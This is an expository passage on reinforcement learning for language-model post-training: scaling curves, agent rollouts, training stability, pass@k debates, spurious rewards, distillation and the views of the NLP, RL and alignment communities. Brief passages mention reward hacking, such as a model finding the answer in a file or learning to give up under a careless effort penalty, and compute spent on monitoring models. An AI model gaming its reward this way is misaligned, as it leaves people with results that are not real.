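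The formula has separate terms for how fast a model improves and the highest level it can reach. Suppose two training recipes both start at 20 percent, with B equal to 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50 percent and gets halfway from its starting point to that ceiling after 5,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 70 percent and gets halfway after 20,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
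|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 62% |

A team that stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours and picked the leader would choose X, but fitting both curves might show that Y would overtake it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes model size as the most important thing to scale in these experiments. A model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed one with 8 billion after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

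The curve predicts success on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, not how useful the model will be elsewhere. Its S shape also implies that returns eventually run out. Microsoft AI and Thinking Machines Lab both report log-linear gains, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. Such gains are compatible with a ceiling because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Developers therefore can't tell from steady progress how close they are to the ceiling.

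Khatri and colleagues published their results a year after o1, too late to have started the shift. A scaling law covering pretraining and reinforcement learning together followed only in July 2026. OpenAI's graphs for o1 had already shown accuracy rising smoothly with training compute, which may have been enough for companies to invest. A fitted curve made it easier to justify runs of Beam's size and to choose between recipes before paying for one.

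### Products that act over many steps

Most of the problems used to demonstrate o1 and R1 had a single written answer, while a coding assistant has to work through many steps. Examples of such work to imitate are harder to find, because programmers publish their finished changes but rarely every command they tried. Companies that wanted to sell agents therefore had a strong reason to use reinforcement learning.

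Microsoft AI gives its model a container, an isolated system with a copy of the project and the software it needs. The model has two tools, one for running commands and one for replacing text in files. It reasons, calls a tool, receives the output and reasons again. This loop follows ReAct, an earlier method from Yao and others. When the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit, a grader runs the hidden tests. Every token the model wrote, across all steps, then gets the same advantage.

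These rollouts can be very long. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of training:

| Type of problem | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
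| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A typical software engineering rollout takes 13 times as long as one in mathematics, so the move to agents accounts for some of the growth in chip time. Lambert also counts the compute needed to run language models that grade the work and to monitor what the trained model does. According to OpenAI, monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored.

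Cursor trained Composer 2 for its own product. The company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and continued pretraining it on text that was mostly code. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, Cursor trained the model with reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Each task ran in its own virtual machine, and a cluster could start more than 500 of these machines per second.

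Some tasks involve more text than the model can handle at once, so Composer 2 pauses to summarize its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training favors summaries that keep what the model needs later.

Customers also care about speed and cost. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort from the reward:

penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

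The effort x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, but going from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. The penalty therefore discourages extra work more on an easy task than on one that already takes hundreds of steps. Antonoglou told Marshall that a model under a careless penalty of this kind "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes the fewest tokens. Reflection addressed this by training Beam for much longer, until it learned to be both brief and successful.

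Customers also want more than code that passes tests. Cursor rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and added further rewards to discourage bad habits it noticed, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab used a grading agent on many tasks to judge how the model had approached the problem. Agent training therefore mixes verifiable rewards with judgments closer to those in RLHF.

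Composer 2 improved on Kimi K2.5 most in work resembling its training. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran the test and 73.0 by its developer's figures, so the improvement could be as large as 8.6 points or as small as 0.7. Both comparisons also combine the effects of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

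Once reinforcement learning worked on mathematics and short programs, demand for agents helped determine where companies applied it next and how much they spent. That demand can't explain why the shift began, because it existed well before the training worked. According to Yao, OpenAI had wanted systems that could operate a computer since its early years.

### Software that stays stable

Long runs also depended on solving tedious numerical problems. Large systems use one program to generate text and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. If the second program gave every token a probability 0.1 percent higher than the first, their probabilities for a whole 10,000-token rollout would differ by a factor of about 22,000. Real errors partly cancel out, but Microsoft AI found that small differences could accumulate until a run collapsed.

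Restoring a version saved before the collapse often didn't help, because its parameters were already damaged. Microsoft AI instead collected about a million reasoning traces from the run, used SFT to train a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them, and continued reinforcement learning from there. The company needed this repair less often as its software improved.

MAI-Thinking-1 and Composer 2 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". A tiny numerical difference can make the two programs send the same token to different experts. Microsoft AI and Cursor both prevent this by recording which experts the first program used and making the second use them too. Training can require surprisingly high precision. When Cursor used a faster, approximate form of arithmetic to convert numbers to a four-bit format, training broke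 down after about a hundred steps.

These fixes made large runs practical, but they came after the first successes, including R1-Zero. Microsoft AI still had to write its own training system to use several thousand GPUs, because it found no open-source system that met its needs. Better software therefore looks more like a response to the shift than its cause, although a run as large as Beam's would hardly be possible without such software.

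### Which causes were necessary

The shift appears to have required both a base model that sometimes succeeds and a reward that remains reliable under long training. Earlier projects lacked one or the other. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to work from random weights, even with a reward that a program could calculate. InstructGPT started from a capable model, but its learned reward limited how long training could usefully continue.

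Developers arguably had both by 2023, more than a year before o1. Yao's point about reasoning may explain part of the delay. Reinforcement learning can adjust only the answer when a model answers immediately, but it can also strengthen ways of planning and checking when the model writes thousands of tokens first. Someone also had to pay for a large run without knowing whether it would work. After OpenAI published o1's results, *Tülu 3* followed in two months and R1 in four. Other developers probably couldn't have moved so quickly if they had still lacked a basic ingredient.

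The other causes mainly affected the speed and scale of the change. Further gains from pretraining were expensive, which made reinforcement learning more attractive, but R1's results would have justified more spending on it anyway. Reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining for R1, and more GPU-hours than pretraining for Beam. Larger collections of tasks, predictable returns, stable software and demand for agents best explain that growth.

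## What reinforcement learning adds to a model, and what it costs

A policy gradient can strengthen only text that the model already writes at least occasionally. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes a model reliable at things it could already do now and then. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, more compute should go to pretraining, and if it creates new ones, more should go to reinforcement learning.

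### Success within k attempts

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 2 percent and its pass@256 is 99.4 percent. Pass@1 measures reliability. Pass@k with a large k, averaged over a set of problems, measures coverage, or how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

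Training can raise pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while lowering pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5 percent of the time, and training raises that rate to 80 percent on half of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 40 percent, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100 percent to 50 percent.

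### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared publicly released models trained with verifiable rewards to the models that training had started from, on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling.

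With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck, so the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning, as did five of six on AIME 2024. Programming problems showed the same crossover, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. Those answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write, which suggests that training had selected among existing solutions, but this check used only two problems. A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every k, so they concluded that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning can extend coverage where reinforcement learning doesn't.

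They limit the conclusion to current methods. None of their models had more than 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the other side, that training on the right sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

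Coverage also has limited practical value. A programmer with a good test suite can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes, but this takes 256 times as much compute as a single attempt. Someone who can't check the answers can't tell which of the 256 is correct.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the abilities were present before reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points even when the rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct.

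Random rewards favor no answer over another, so on average they should not push the model in any direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO, which at the usual setting removes any further benefit from raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its starting value. A token at 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.08. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, and over many updates the model shifts toward outputs it already found likely.

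For this model, that included a useful habit of reasoning in code without running it. The share of answers that used it rose from 65 to over 90 percent. The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Choshen and colleagues found a similar effect in translation, where a constant reward worked as well as BLEU.

The explanation is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two rivals:

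- *Memorized problems.* Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.
- *Model strength.* Other researchers calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that clipping makes outputs more predictable, but that this alone doesn't improve them.

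The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. On a benchmark the model can't have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Memorization is therefore a serious possible explanation for the gains from random rewards, although it doesn't explain why code reasoning increased.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. Shao's team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that, without any training, a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over the default prompt, which makes the score a poor measure of the model's ability.

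*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how far a model can improve without feedback on correctness. When its experiments also replaced the questions with random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards as a control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B required a verifier. Many studies of reinforcement learning relied on this model, and their reported gains need the same adjustment.

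### A controlled test in chess

Nobody knows exactly what a language model saw in trillions of tokens of pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether an ability it shows after reinforcement learning is new. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by reproducing the whole training sequence in chess. Their models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and use four for each move: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a flag for special cases such as check.

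1. *Pretraining.* Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The models learned to write out several possible continuations of a position and then commit to the best. This reasoning consisted entirely of chess moves.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The models practiced on puzzles with GRPO, making eight attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

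The team removed every pretraining game that contained a position from the puzzles, so a model couldn't recall the answer as Qwen may have done. The team then ran the third stage on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining.

The results followed a joint scaling law for both kinds of training:

success rate = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, 10^20 arithmetic operations. The first term, f(L), is the success rate at C_ref, which rises as the loss falls. The second, g(N, T), is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. If f were 30 percent and g were 5 percentage points, the model would solve 25 percent of puzzles at 10^19 operations, 30 percent at 10^20 and 35 percent at 10^21.

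Pretraining therefore raises the level a model reaches and makes it improve faster. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added a little under 2 points to g. Model size had a weaker effect. Surprisingly, the pretraining loss predicted success after long reinforcement learning better than success before any reinforcement learning.

The law is log-linear in compute, so it can't show where the gains end. When the researchers held out one run and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 1.9 points. When they held out every run of the largest model, which had 680 million parameters, the typical error was 4.8 points. This larger error is a reason to be cautious about extending the curve to models hundreds of times larger.

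### The best split of the budget

Shen and colleagues used the law to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning on a weak model achieves little. The best share for reinforcement learning then grows with the budget, from about 20 percent when the best model size is 50 million parameters to about 28 percent when it is 680 million. Missing the best share by a few percentage points makes little difference.

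Developers have moved in the same direction. A rough estimate is that reinforcement learning for Beam took about 0.6 times as much arithmetic as pretraining, or about 38 percent of the two combined. The chess figures don't predict that share, but they make the trend less surprising.

This split is best for pass@1. For pass@16, reinforcement learning added almost nothing in the larger models and sometimes slightly hurt performance, and additional pretraining was often more useful. This agrees with Yue's results, in a setting where memorized answers can't be the cause.

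The team also ran a limited form of the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretraining 14 versions on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining again reached higher scores and improved faster under reinforcement learning.

### What training did to the moves

A chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, so the team could estimate the probability of each one before and after training. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's preferences, it would in effect raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results. Squaring, for example, would change the probabilities of two moves from 60 and 40 percent to 69 and 31 percent. In the 50-million-parameter model the team examined, the best single power accounted for only 17 percent of the overall change after 750 updates.

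On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and training made it more likely. On harder ones, training sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. But it often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. These gains and losses partly cancel out, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat while pass@1 rose.

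In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95 percent of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and the right move then became the most probable during 750 updates of reinforcement learning. The models also considered more and better candidate moves in their reasoning, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

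### When reliability becomes a new ability

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tail discovery begins with a move whose probability is small but not zero. A move with a 1 percent chance turns up within 256 attempts 92 percent of the time, so by Yue's measure the model could already make it. But an opponent would see a move the model had almost never made before.

On long tasks, the difference in definitions matters less. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a quadrillion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99 percent, the model completes the task about 61 percent of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now complete a task that it would not have completed before in any feasible number of attempts. Because there are no successes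 to reinforce at the start, training has to begin with shorter tasks or reward partial progress.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that more reinforcement learning lets leading models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of compute at the time of answering. Yue and colleagues' evidence doesn't contradict this, since it comes from problems with a single written answer. They themselves suggest that practice over many turns in an environment could be a way past the base model's limits.

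Reinforcement learning is therefore best understood as making rare successes common. This makes a model more reliable on competition problems, and on software tasks with hundreds of steps it can give the model an ability that the base model lacked in practice.

### The information in a pass/fail reward

Making rare successes common is expensive, partly because each rollout yields so little feedback. The average information in a pass/fail reward, measured in bits, is

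−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| Chance of success | Average information per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits |

R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore produced at most 5.3 million bits of information about correctness, or about 660 kilobytes.

The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that pretraining text contains about 3 bits of information per token, and notes as a check that GPT-4's parameters could store roughly that much for each token of its training data. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of pretraining text supply about 30,000 bits, while a rollout of the same length supplies at most one bit.

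*bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, separates two causes:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

Reinforcement learning teaches a model little per unit of compute. A long rollout takes a lot of compute, and its single score carries little information, especially early in training, when the model usually fails.

### Replies to the counting argument

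In *sft v rl* (2025), which collects several researchers' replies, Rishabh Agarwal points out that confirming a rare success should change the model more than confirming a common one. A one-in-a-million success carries about 20 bits of information, and a one-in-ten success about 3.3. But the model gains little per attempt when successes are rare. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a success carries about 10 bits and takes a thousand attempts on average, which is about 0.01 bits per attempt.

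Susan Zhang's reply is stronger. The one-bit limit comes from giving each rollout a single pass/fail score, which reinforcement learning doesn't require. If developers score intermediate steps or individual tokens, the amount of information can grow with the length of the rollout.

Developers can also choose problems on which the reward is informative. Microsoft AI's filter excludes problems with a success rate below 10 percent, so each rollout provides at least 0.47 bits at the start of training. The figure of 0.011 bits therefore applies more to a badly chosen problem than to a typical training run.

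A more basic objection is that bits differ in value. Much of the information in pretraining text concerns wording, names and other details that don't affect whether a program works, while a reward measures exactly that. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes at first agreeing with Ord's reasoning, then finding the continued success of reinforcement learning "pretty mysterious". Ord's count explains well why reinforcement learning needs so many rollouts, but R1-Zero's fivefold improvement on AIME shows that it is a poor guide to whether they are worth the compute.

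### How the cost grows

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, doesn't depend on counting bits. He compares training OpenAI's reasoning models longer with letting them reason longer about each question. From the published benchmark results, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Early increases in training were affordable only because the starting amount was small. He expects further increases to become impractical soon, leaving developers dependent on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

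The starting amount of reinforcement learning has become more important since R1. If reinforcement learning uses 5 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total for the two stages by 43 percent. If it uses 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining, as with Beam, the same increase makes the total almost seven times as large.

Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning often costs less than more training for tasks that a model can already solve by reasoning longer. But it considers the data on reinforcement learning limited and thinks developers have probably made the training much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so long reasoning may not stay expensive. Ord's exchange rate also doesn't apply to tasks that no amount of reasoning could have solved. Companies have so far found larger runs worth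 buying, as Beam and Inkling 2 Small show, but the next tenfold increase may not be worth its price.

### Copying a trained model

Once one model has learned a skill, another can acquire it with far less computation through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of another, the teacher. For its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates, and the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 scored 72.6 percent. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

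That was ordinary distillation, which is SFT on text that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes four steps:

1. Load the teacher, which stays fixed throughout.
2. Have the student write rollouts, as in reinforcement learning.
3. Run the teacher over each rollout to find the probability it would have given every token.
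4. Use the difference between the two log-probabilities as each token's advantage, and apply a policy-gradient update.

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so the update makes the token less likely. If the student gives a token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is about +1.1, and the update makes the token more likely. Averaged over the student's text, the update reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

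A rollout of 10,000 tokens now receives 10,000 scores. In one example, the student is given a question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the wrong lines of thought. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from everything before it.

The saving is large. Thinking Machines cites these figures from Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models:

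| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because the student had a stronger model to learn from. In a cleaner test, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. The copy also used shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so the company estimates that reinforcement learning took 50 to 100 times as much compute.

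In that experiment, the student learned only what reinforcement learning had already found. Thinking Machines concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on search, trying variations until one works. The student needs only the final strategy and can skip the earlier versions.

On-policy distillation uses a reinforcement learning procedure, since it passes both tests, but its goal is imitation. The student scores highest when it behaves exactly like the teacher, and without a further reward, the objective gives the student no credit for answers better than the teacher's.

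### Training specialists and merging them

In 2026, several developers adopted this division of labor. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each kind of work, then merged the specialists into one student model by on-policy distillation. Each specialist can have its own rewards and schedule, and a problem in one training run doesn't affect the others.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) describes such a recipe. Each teacher trains on rewards designed for its own domain. The student then writes answers to prompts from all the domains, and the matching teacher scores them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows the same outline. DeepSeek trains specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, giving each one SFT and then GRPO, before merging them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve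 specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. Because only one teacher scores each answer, adding teachers doesn't increase the compute spent on scoring. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used only two teachers for Beam, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

The recipes differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. The basic method compares probabilities only for the token the student wrote, while DeepSeek, Reflection and the Solar team compare them for every token in the vocabulary. At any point in the text, both versions give the same update on average, but the full comparison is less noisy and takes more memory and data transfer. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used the full comparison with more than ten teachers.

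*MOPD* (2026) reports that its student, the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, matched or exceeded the relevant specialist on most benchmarks. But a stronger teacher is of little use if its way of writing is too far from the student's. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics specialist, which came from the same starting model as the student, with a stronger model from outside, and training became unstable. In the version that compared only the most probable tokens, training collapsed after about 18 updates, and one benchmark score fell from 51.8 to 0.9.

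### Whether distillation replaces reinforcement learning

A developer who wants a good small model and has access to a better one can use distillation in place of most reinforcement learning. The R1 and Qwen3 results both support this. A developer trying to build the best model in the world can't do the same, because there is no better model to distill from.

The specialist recipes depend on reinforcement learning for this reason. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that two specialists with the same base model can be merged without any training, through a direct calculation on each layer that uses a few hundred of the specialists' own answers. The merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist. Merging may therefore come to need very little compute, but producing the specialists still takes reinforcement learning.

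Some developers also put a reward back into the merger. As *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes, MiMo-V2.5 adds a score for the outcome to the teacher's score for each token:

advantage = distillation advantage + α × outcome advantage

The weight α sets how much the outcome counts. The second term can favor a successful answer to which the teacher assigns a low probability, so the student is no longer limited to what its teacher can do.

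Not every developer trains specialists. Thinking Machines Lab, which did much to popularize on-policy distillation, trained Inkling 2 Small in one large reinforcement learning run. Reflection merged its specialists by distillation but still used more GPU-hours for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

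## Three research identities: language processing, reinforcement learning and alignment

The people who design these training recipes come from several research communities that ask different questions about the same models. Reinforcement learning is both a method and a field, meaning a group of researchers who share questions, standards for a good answer and places to publish. An engineer can therefore use a reinforcement learning method such as the policy gradient every day without belonging to the field.

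Alignment, the third community in this history, studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

| | NLP | Reinforcement learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Human language and programs that handle it | Agents that learn from the results of their actions | The gap between what people want from a system and what it does |
| Success | Better results on a language task, or a better account of language | More reward over time, from less experience | Intended behavior, even when nobody is checking |
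| Main venues | ACL, EMNLP | Machine learning conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS; journals such as *Nature* | The same machine learning conferences; reports from companies and institutes |
| View of a language model | Language to process or explain | A policy that could learn from experience | A capable system that may pursue the wrong goal |

ACL is the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and EMNLP is another large NLP conference. The columns describe tendencies, and many researchers fit more than one.

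### One training run in three vocabularies

In the "17 × 24" example, the model wrote 408, 398, 418 and 384, and only the first earned a reward. An NLP researcher would call this question answering, with 408 as the reference and exact match as the metric, so the model scores 25 percent. The researcher would then analyze the errors. Two wrong answers are off by ten, which suggests a slip in carrying, and 384 is 16 × 24. The researcher might also ask the question in words, or in Thai. GRPO gives every wrong answer the same advantage, −0.58, regardless of the type of error.

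The NLP description leaves out how the model learns. A model trained only by imitation could have written the same four answers and received the same score. The description also doesn't explain why the model's own mistakes are useful training data.

A reinforcement learning researcher would describe a policy with an expected reward of 0.25 and an update that raises that reward. This description explains the learning but omits the language, so replacing each token with its own arbitrary symbol would not change it. It also takes the starting policy as given, although the model gets one answer in four right only because of what it learned from human text.

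An alignment researcher would start with what somebody wanted. A student with a multiplication problem may want the correct product or the steps for finding it, but the verifier checks only the product. A model can receive a reward of 1 by multiplying, guessing or finding the answer in a file, and training strengthens whichever method it used. This description leaves out how efficiently the model learns, and it would apply equally to a model trained by imitation.

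### What language researchers think they study

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the NLP community for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* about six months before ChatGPT came out. They asked people to agree or disagree with 32 statements and to predict how many of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 researchers with at least two recent publications at ACL venues, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and Twitter users probably were too.

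| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

Half the respondents thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax. Two thirds thought most published NLP research had dubious scientific value.

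The 17 percent figure is weak evidence of a failed forecast, because the statement concerned "established existing techniques". A researcher could reject it and still expect a new kind of training to succeed. The survey shows how little attention that possibility received. None of its 32 statements mentions human feedback, although InstructGPT had come out months earlier. Reinforcement learning appears once, as an example in a statement about progress toward artificial general intelligence.

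Quanta Magazine (2025) published an oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania recalled trying GPT-3 on the topics of his students' dissertations and thinking he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that ChatGPT made the problems many researchers were working on disappear in a day. A week later, people at EMNLP were asking whether it would be the last NLP conference.

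Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had worked on classifying the sentiment of sentences, said such questions had become peripheral as the whole field turned to generating text. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen was less worried, because she didn't think anyone had solved language. The interviews are good evidence of what the change felt like, but not of how many researchers changed direction, because they cover only 19 selected people.

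In August 2024, the association's president, Emily Bender, argued against this change in her address, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (Bender, 2024). In her account, NLP researchers ask how languages differ, how to build and evaluate tools such as translation systems, and which techniques work for which tasks, while AI researchers ask how to build "thinking machines" that match or surpass people. She argues that trying to prove a machine intelligent distorts research by encouraging vague benchmarks, comparisons with closed models, and datasets so large that nobody can be sure the test questions aren't in them. Evidence that a Qwen model had memorized many MATH-500 problems seems to strengthen her concern about datasets.

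Yoav Goldberg, who had earlier written up Schulman's case for reinforcement learning, replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He agrees with Bender's title but thinks she attacks a straw man. Her description of AI covers investors, billionaires and believers in a coming singularity, but he says few academic AI researchers fit it. He also defends comparisons with closed models when they are relevant to a paper's claim.

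Goldberg and Bender disagree most deeply about reasoning. Goldberg at first thought the new research on reasoning was no longer about language. He changed his mind because people reason in language, and because understanding what someone means takes reasoning. In his view, training a model to work through "17 × 24" in writing is NLP, though it hardly fits Bender's list of questions.

Goldberg is right that reasoning and language are hard to separate, but reinforcement learning can separate them, as it did in R1-Zero's hard-to-read reasoning. R1-Zero used language as a tool for getting answers, and studying that is different from studying how people use language.

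Philip Resnik drew a similar distinction in July 2026, in a keynote that ACL (2026) scheduled for its main conference. According to his summary in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, the field is suffering a "success catastrophe". It has shifted from studying language as language to treating it as an input and output format for AI systems, and from adding to knowledge to preparing young researchers for jobs in industry. He fears that ACL will become another machine learning conference.

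Resnik counts NLP as the engineering branch of computational linguistics. Goldberg says computational linguists have a very hard time getting papers into ACL. In ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, a computational linguist who publishes at ACL disagrees with both Bender and Goldberg. He argues that stricter borders between fields would harm computational linguistics, NLP and machine learning, and calls "AI" a marketing term rather than a discipline.

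The same Language Log post offers a more hopeful history, in which research communities shrink almost to nothing and later grow again. Resnik thinks this cycle has broken because the dominant methods now require enormous resources that few organizations have. The amount of compute used in recent training runs supports his point about resources. But much of the work Bender wants to protect, such as describing a language's grammar, never needed those resources, and its survival depends more on reviewers and employers.

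### Whether language models learn from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether language models lead toward or away from agents that learn for themselves. David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton developed many of the field's basic methods. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science. They expect agents to learn mainly from data generated by their own actions, in streams of experience that last for months or years.

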